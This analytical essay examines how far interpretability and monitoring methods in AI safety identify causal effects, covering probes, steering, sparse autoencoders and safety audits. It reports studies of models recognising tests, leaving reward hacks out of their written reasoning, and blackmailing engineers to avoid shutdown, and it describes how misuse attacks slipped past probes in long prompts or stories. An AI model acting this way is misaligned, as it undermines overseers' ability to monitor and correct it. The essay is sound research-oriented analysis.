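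The 50 harmful requests that the chatbot answered and the 50 harmless requests that it refused help to separate these possibilities. A direction that represents real harm should be high for the first group, while one that represents the decision to refuse should be high for the second. But a direction that represents *perceived* harm should also be high for the second group if the chatbot refused requests such as "How do I kill a Python process?" because it misread them as being about violence. To tell perceived harm from refusal, the researcher could also ask the model to rate how dangerous each request is. If changing the direction raises those ratings as well as refusals, perceived harm is the better label.

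Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three criteria for representation. An internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The Python question would be a case of misrepresentation, which would explain a wrong refusal. A probe addresses only the first criterion.

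| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal can be decoded from the layer. | A probe that works on new requests and does much better than on random labels | The model may not use the information. |
| Changing the direction alters refusal. | Reruns with the direction changed, compared with equally large changes in other directions | The direction may stand for something else, or the change may work through an unusual route. |
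| The model computes with refusal. | Removing the direction disrupts ordinary refusals, the effects carry over to new requests, and tests rule out related concepts | Another description may fit the same tests. |

### Steering and its side effects

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to a layer's values $h$ as the model runs, giving $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. Andy Arditi and others showed in 2024 that steering can make a model refuse. This is useful for someone who only wants more refusals, but many different directions can have that effect.

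Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of two internal values, one for how dangerous a request seems and one for how rude it seems. The first value also affects the model's danger ratings, and the second also affects its tone.

| Added to danger and rudeness | Change in refusal score | Change in danger rating | Change in coldness of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
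| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

A researcher who measures only refusals would find these three directions equally good, and might call any of them "the refusal direction". Their side effects reveal the difference. More generally, if later layers read some other concept along a direction $w$, steering changes that reading by

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v) - w\cdot h = \alpha\, w\cdot v.$$

Steering a network along a direction $v$ also shifts its state along another direction $w$ unless the two are at right angles. For example, if the directions for refusal and formality have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, steering towards refusal with a strength of 10 also shifts formality by 3. Strong steering can also put the network in states that no input would produce.

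Joshi and colleagues cite several studies in which such problems arose. Tan and others (2024) found that a direction can decode a concept well but fail to steer behaviour reliably, and other teams found that steering was less predictable on new kinds of input. Miller and others (2026) reduced interference between features by adding a training penalty that pushes their directions towards right angles. Joshi and colleagues conclude that successful steering finds a control handle. They want further evidence to show that the handle is the model's own concept: it should work across different kinds of input, affect little else, and combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.

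### Sparse autoencoders

To find a steering direction, researchers usually choose a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder looks for candidate directions without labels. It converts a layer's values $x$ into a list of *latents* $f$, most of which are zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

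The function $\sigma$ keeps the latents from going below zero and switches most of them off. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and its value sets how much of that direction to add. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on active latents, often the sum of their values, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accurate reconstruction. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and give it a name, such as "refusal".

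Good reconstruction can't show that the latents are the right ones, because mixing them in a reversible way and undoing the mixing in the decoder gives identical output. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but it favours sparser latents whether or not they are the right ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes.

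Suppose the network represents a blue square by adding a "blue" direction to a "square" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. An autoencoder with six latents, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds it by setting two latents to 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent of length 1 would rebuild it equally well with a value of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In a large autoencoder, the penalty therefore favours learning all nine combinations, although the network uses only six directions. An autoencoder with room for seven latents could add any one of the nine combinations to the basic six. If all combinations are equally common, these nine sets of latents get exactly the same score.

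Leask and colleagues tested whether real autoencoders find the same set of features. They used eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. They called a latent *novel* if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle). Adding novel latents generally improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one that responded to "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

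In reporting the result, Lin and Liu say that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features are absent from the smaller one. The figure probably comes from an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which gives 35%. But for the autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, both the post and the paper give 657 novel latents, or 43% of the larger autoencoder's total. The share also depends on the cutoff of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Of the 879 latents above the cutoff, 281 also improved the smaller autoencoder when added one at a time.

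Chance differences in training seem to explain little of this gap, because autoencoders of the same size shared 94% of their latents by the same measure. (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.)

Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large autoencoder's latents, to see whether those latents had parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany and a few other concepts, including words that start with a capital E. The breakdown is approximate, since the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, the result is good evidence that at least some latents are combinations of simpler ones.

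The same could happen with refusal. A small autoencoder might have one refusal latent, while a larger one has separate latents for refusing questions about weapons and about medicine. Switching off "the refusal feature" would then have different effects depending on which autoencoder the researcher used. Each result would be correct for the latent she switched off, but neither would show how the model itself divides refusal. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

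### Good explanations of random networks

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often use language models to explain them. A model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. To test the description, a model receives texts with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the latent. A high score means the description predicts when the latent is active.

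In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing. The scores were similar in many settings and overlapped for the largest model, though the trained versions of smaller models scored more clearly above the random ones. Scores were close to chance in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared, so the test does not give everything a high score.

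A network with random weights still passes along information about which word it is reading. The latents for these networks tended to respond to one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. A latent that responds to the word "sorry" could therefore get an excellent score even in a random network, which can't write a sentence or refuse a request. The description would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned the concept of refusal.

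Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every autoencoder result with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. Both suggestions seem right, because the explanation score is a validation metric on which a network without any learned concepts can also do well. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

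Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a concept plays its supposed part in a whole computation. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changes to the network have the same consequences as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the match is exact if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal L_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

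for every intervention $i$ under consideration. $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm, $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega(i)$ is the algorithm's version of the intervention. It must make no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or intervenes on the algorithm directly.

One standard task shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

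| Input | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | Same | Different | No |
| D E F F | Different | Same | No |
| A A B C, with the first-pair value from D E F F | Different | Different | Yes |

The network answers "no" to both A A B C and D E F F. If it uses this algorithm, copying the right internal values from the run on D E F F into the run on A A B C should change the second run's answer to "yes". There would be no obvious reason to expect this change if the network handled the task some other way. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

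Individual neurons rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables. Geiger and others reported in 2024 that they could not match groups of neurons in a trained network to the variables of one algorithm, but could after rotating a layer's values, which means reading them along new directions. Researchers usually train the rotation so that swapping values between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This raises the question of how flexible the matching should be.

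### How flexible matching can fit almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with a reversible function of any complexity, and proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different values in each layer.
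- Some setting of each layer can produce every possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The reason is roughly that if every input produces different activations in a layer, a flexible enough function can recover the input from those activations and look up what the algorithm would have computed. It can then set the activations to values that produce the required output. The function therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only encodes the input.

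The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, so Sutter's team also tried to learn some. On the indirect-object task, a flexible function reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex function matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

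The learned functions had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. In the task with four objects, flexible functions also stayed at about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from there. Sutter and colleagues think a larger function would have succeeded.

Defenders of causal abstraction can answer that nobody should allow arbitrary functions. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and most researchers permit only linear ones, such as rotations. One reason is that later layers can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But Róbert Csordás and others found small recurrent networks that do, storing a sequence of symbols by using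 the same directions at different magnitudes for different positions.

The experiments give the defenders some support. As the Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of linear matching rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while flexible matching was nearly perfect throughout. However, linear matching sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so a rotation may also supply part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues add that a method that assumes linear storage can't be used to test whether storage is linear. They have no general rule for how complex a matching function should be.

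Restricting the function is a good reply if researchers choose the restriction before they see the results and treat it as an assumption. They should also repeat the analysis on a random network and on new kinds of input, since either check would have revealed the problem with the flexible functions in these experiments. To study refusal, they could copy the perceived-harm value from a request about explosives into a run on a request about baking. If the model then refused, rated the request as dangerous, and did the same for topics that the researchers had not used to find the value, that would be good evidence that it computes with perceived harm.

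### Conditions for recovering concepts

Identifiability theory asks which assumptions would leave only one possible set of concepts. In *causal representation learning*, researchers suppose that a set of underlying concepts $c$ generates the data through an unknown process. They then look for conditions under which a learned function $\phi$ of a network's activations $a$ must satisfy

$$\phi(a) = PDc,$$

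where $P$ changes the order of the concepts and $D$ changes their scale. The order and the units may be arbitrary, but each learned feature corresponds to one concept. Without assumptions beyond a good fit to the data, this is impossible in general, because mixtures of the concepts can fit equally well.

Variation in the data can supply the missing information. Suppose a researcher compares pairs of conversations in a network where perceived harm moves a layer's activations along a direction $u$ and refusal moves them along a direction $v$.

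- If harm and refusal always change together by equal amounts, every difference between two conversations is a multiple of $u+v$. No method can recover $u$ and $v$ from these differences.
- If they change in varying proportions, the differences reveal the plane that contains $u$ and $v$, but many other pairs of directions span the same plane.
- If some pairs differ only in harm and others only in refusal, the differences lie along $u$ or along $v$. A method that looks for the sparsest explanation can then find both directions.

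*Sparse shift autoencoders*, which Shruti Joshi and others introduced in 2025, learn from paired texts in this way. Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, if the changes are varied enough. They warn that if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method will not recover either one separately.

Researchers can check part of this assumption for a concept they already know. For refusal, they need harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, like the 100 in the earlier example. Checking it is much harder for concepts that nobody has thought of, because no one has a list of the concepts in a language model. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers have begun to find sufficient conditions for some classes of concepts, but that whether those conditions hold when people use the models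 is still a practical question. Proving that a concept can be recovered also doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers would still have to intervene on it.

The theory is useful even where its assumptions are doubtful, because it predicts particular failures. Subhash Kantamneni and others found that probes built on sparse autoencoders can fail on data unlike their training data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to training data that varied too little to determine which features should carry over. The model may instead represent the concept differently in the new setting. Researchers could test these explanations by retraining the probes on data where the concepts vary separately, which should fix the failures only if the first explanation is right.

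## What this means for trust in AI safety tools

AI developers now use probes to detect misuse, so a probe that fails on new data is a practical problem. A monitor only has to predict which requests are harmful, so it can use anything correlated with harm, just as stork counts can help predict birth rates. People who want to know why a model acted, or what a change to it will do, need an identified effect.

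| Use | What people want to know | Needs an identified effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A probe flags harmful requests | How many harmful and harmless requests it will flag in use | No |
| An audit suppresses a model's signs of recognising a test | How the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test | Yes |
| Someone reads a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted | Whether it would have acted differently without the stated reason | Yes |
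| A developer says that a training method made a model safer | How much more often the model would misbehave in use without the method | Yes |

### Probes as monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read values that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes anyway, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. All the test prompts differed in some way from the training prompts.

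| Error | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks missed in conversations that turn harmful | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks missed after a model hid them in a story | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

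The attention probe missed one in ten short attacks but almost nine in ten attacks placed inside hundreds of thousands of words of code, so testing it only on short attacks would have been misleading. Averaging is part of the reason. If 100 attack tokens score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is still about −1. A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks. Using the single highest score instead finds the attack, but a harmless token may also score high in a prompt that long, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

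An error rate describes a particular population of prompts, and short prompts were the wrong population here. No causal assumption failed. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, with a miss rate of 1.34%, but at 22 times the training cost.

Even if the error rates are correct, the monitor's usefulness also depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of every million requests are attacks and the selected probe has the error rates in the top two rows, it will catch 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of the requests it flags will be attacks. This is one reason to pass doubtful cases to a language model. Kramár's team found that doing so for about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

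Trust in a safety tool also depends on the labels used to train and test it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used a language model to judge which pieces of text were harmful, and left unlabelled pieces out of both training and evaluation. The scores therefore measure agreement with the judge on the pieces it labelled. If the judge misses some kind of attack, a probe can miss it too and still get a perfect score.

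Causal questions arise again once the monitor is in use, because people whose requests it blocks will try other wording. Its error rate then depends partly on how they respond, which can't be learned from records made before its launch. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The November paper on cyber misuse leaves open whether its probes would work against a model that tries to evade them, especially if developers also use the probes' scores in training. A claim that the monitor prevents cyberattacks would also be causal, and showing that it blocks harmful requests would not be enough to support it, since a blocked attacker may use another company's model.

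### Audits that suppress recognition of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In 2025, Anthropic investigated test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by finding directions inside the model that distinguish tests from real use, suppressing them, and running the tests again.

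The estimand is the rate at which the model would misbehave in the same situations if it took them for real. The audit identifies the effect of subtracting a certain direction, at a certain strength, on behaviour in those tests. This gives the estimand only if the subtraction removes the model's recognition that it is being tested and does nothing else. As with steering towards refusal, a change in behaviour doesn't establish what the direction represents.

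Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and in 8% after an auditor suppresses its "test" direction. Any large disturbance might make a model behave erratically, so the auditor should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. If those give 7% on average, most of the increase has nothing to do with recognising tests. If the auditor tries 19 random directions and the "test" direction has a larger effect than all of them, the chance of that result would be 1 in 20 if the "test" direction were no different from the others.

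Random directions are a rather weak control. In a layer with $d$ values, a random direction of length 1 typically has a dot product of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given direction, or 0.014 when $d$ is 5,000. It therefore barely affects any one concept that the model uses, so a direction for almost any real concept might have a larger effect. Directions for other concepts would be a harder test. Fiction is an obvious candidate. Test scenarios are often contrived, so a direction that separates them from real conversations could partly measure how much a text reads like a story.

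If the behaviour does not change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the information may have survived along another route, as happened when backup heads took over from the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. The auditor can check for leftover recognition by asking the model, with the direction still suppressed, whether it is in a test. If it answers yes as often as before, the audit has not tested how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

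The audit is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If suppressing the "test" direction increases misbehaviour much more than suppressing other directions does, a developer has good reason to distrust the original scores, even without knowing exactly what the direction represents.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text alone can't establish what caused the answer, just as a person's account of their motives can't establish why they acted. For example, if a model writes that it refused a request because the request was dangerous, the causal claim is that it would not have refused if it had classified the request as safe.

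Researchers can test such accounts by supplying a cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The design identifies the effect of the hint, apart from some random variation between runs, so the missing mentions are real omissions. But the percentages apply only to hints, and a model may mention other influences more or less often.

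The models in that test are old now, and a newer one could be more candid or better at leaving things out. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

Training can also change how much the reasoning reveals. In their October 2026 account for Google, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts in question are *reward hacks*, ways to get a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

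| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Use of words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone judging the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking much less, while its solutions suggested that it was hacking more. If the other figures are right, the 61% can't be the fall in the number of openly discussed hacks. Out of 100 hacks at the start, the model discussed about 89. A 61% fall would leave 35, and if those were the 63.6% of hacks that it still discussed at the end, the total would have dropped to about 54 instead of rising. So the model probably also used fewer hacking-related words for each hack it discussed.

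Google says the penalty on the reasoning caused the change in wording. The evidence is that talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This works like difference-in-differences with only one training run in each group, but the contrast is large and the explanation is plausible. The comparison that Cheng quotes concerns only the wording, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra hacking. Models often learn to hack more as training goes on, and this one might have done so without the penalty.

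Monitoring a model's written reasoning can still be useful even if that reasoning doesn't cause anything. A reader looking for openly discussed hacks could have caught about 89% of the hacks at the start of the run and 64% at the end. This decline is the best argument for Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It also means that a reader should take an admission seriously but not treat the absence of one as evidence of good behaviour.

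### Claims that training made a model safer

Developers are well placed to measure what a training method does, because they can train a model with and without it from the same starting point. The two models then differ only in the method and in random variation between runs. The weak point is usually the outcome, because developers measure behaviour in a test, while the effect they want to estimate is on behaviour in use.

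Earlier research had tested models in fictional ethical dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that training a model on similar dilemmas with good responses improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would therefore have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

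According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to those responses lowered it to 3%. The article also reports that 3 million tokens of advice to people with ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. In the advice data, the user rather than the model faces the dilemma, so a better score is less likely to come from learning what the test looks like. That makes the score better evidence about behaviour elsewhere. However, the separate audits are also tests, and behaviour in use could differ from behaviour in both.

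A method's effect can also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about their *model spec*, a statement of how the model should behave. Two models given the same later training could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The later training therefore has no single effect across models, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

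Such results can be uncertain even when they rest on many test questions. If a developer trains one model with a method and one without, then asks each 10,000 questions, the margin of error will be tiny, but it applies only to the difference between those two models. A second pair trained from different random starting values might give a different result. For a claim about the method, the sample size is the number of training runs, which in this study would be one per group.

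### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some safety commitments now depend on a causal estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one such threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when this is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. Besides measuring or forecasting its progress, Anthropic therefore has to estimate a counterfactual, which is how fast it would have progressed without AI's help.

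A randomised experiment is the cleanest way to estimate part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

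METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For developers from the original study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. But METR explained that these results were unreliable because some developers had declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

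Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks from 20 hours to 2, and the other half take 10 hours either way. Across all tasks, AI cuts the average time from 15 hours to 6. If the developer submits only the second kind, a perfectly randomised experiment will find no effect. Exchangeability holds among the submitted tasks and the estimate is right for them, but it doesn't measure the effect across all the developer's tasks, which is what people want to know.

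METR also reports two problems that arose after randomisation, which can bias the estimate even for the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them, so the completed tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR considers these problems less serious than the selection of developers and tasks, and thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026.

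Fixing the task in advance stops developers from choosing it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This identifies the advantage of one model over another on one task. It doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it, or how much faster a whole company progresses.

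A whole company has no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data and interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

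The 1.9 figure compares two periods, so it measures a change but doesn't identify its cause. The 80% is the causal claim, and readers have little to check it against because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the missing parts include the reasons for this attribution. Outsiders can't easily check the speed-up either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the speed-up is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

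Computing power is the main rival explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45},$$

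where labour includes the work done by AI. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more computing power for them. Allowing for that purchase brings the share due to AI below 50%.

Part of this disagreement is about the estimand. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by four and Anthropic also quadruples its computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, the extra labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast, and both together would make it four times as fast. If Anthropic bought the computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI's total effect includes the purchase and is the full factor of four. If Anthropic would have bought it anyway, AI's contribution is a factor of 2.1. Benchmark data can't settle which is right, because the answer depends on what Anthropic would have bought if AI hadn't made its researchers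 faster. The policy, at least in Cotra's summary, is also unclear on this point, since it contrasts AI automation with growth in computing power and doesn't mention growth that AI caused.

Asking staff is a poor substitute. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly twelvefold speed-up. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Developers in the 2025 experiment got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is a good reason for caution.

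None of this shows that METR's guess is mistaken, and METR saw evidence that its critics did not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. On November 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A threshold that requires only a plausible attribution is sensible here. If the company had to wait for an identified effect, it might never act, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

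### Whether success on well-chosen tasks is enough

Neel Nanda and others (2025) take the pragmatic view that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. This means giving little weight to internal scores, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input. That is good advice, because random networks can do well on some of those scores.

The attention probe illustrates the reply from Joshi and colleagues that a method can pass the test task and still fail at the real goal. The probe's results on short attacks were consistent both with detecting attacks anywhere and with detecting them only when there is little other text. Testing it on long prompts distinguished between these possibilities. Someone had to think of using long prompts, but nobody had to know what the probe relied on.

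This suggests that the two sides are closer than they appear, and Joshi and colleagues also accept that some tasks need less identification than others. Suppose a model's internal values contain perceived harm $p$ and formality $f$, but a researcher has found only the mixtures $s = p+f$ and $d = p-f$. A monitor for harm can use the mixtures without any loss, because

$$p = \tfrac12 s + \tfrac12 d.$$

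Lowering $s$ by 2 while holding $d$ fixed lowers both harm and formality by 1, so someone who edited $s$ thinking it was "harm" would also make the model less formal. In the scheme that Joshi and colleagues propose, classification can work with mixtures of concepts like these. Steering requires researchers to separate groups of related concepts, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires them to separate every concept from the others.

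The pragmatic view is therefore right about monitors, and a tool can deserve trust without an identified mechanism if its users need only predictions and can find out how often it is wrong. Its error rate is hard to measure when attacks are rare. In the example with 100 attacks per million requests, the selected probe misses about nine, so a reviewer would have to read over 100,000 unflagged requests to expect to find one missed attack. A developer can plant known attacks instead, but must then argue that real attacks are similar. The tool also needs retesting whenever its users, the monitored model or the training process changes in response to it, as Google's penalty shows.

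A developer can sometimes establish a tool's effect without understanding how it works, by randomising its use. For example, to find out whether a second monitor prevents misuse, a company could switch it on for a random half of accounts while keeping the first monitor on for all of them. This would identify the effect of the second monitor as a whole, provided that blocked attackers don't move to accounts in the other half. Such a trial is much less useful for rare disasters, because the company can't wait for enough of them to compare the groups. It has to rely instead on claims about what a model would do in situations that haven't happened yet, and a good record on ordinary requests does little to support those claims.
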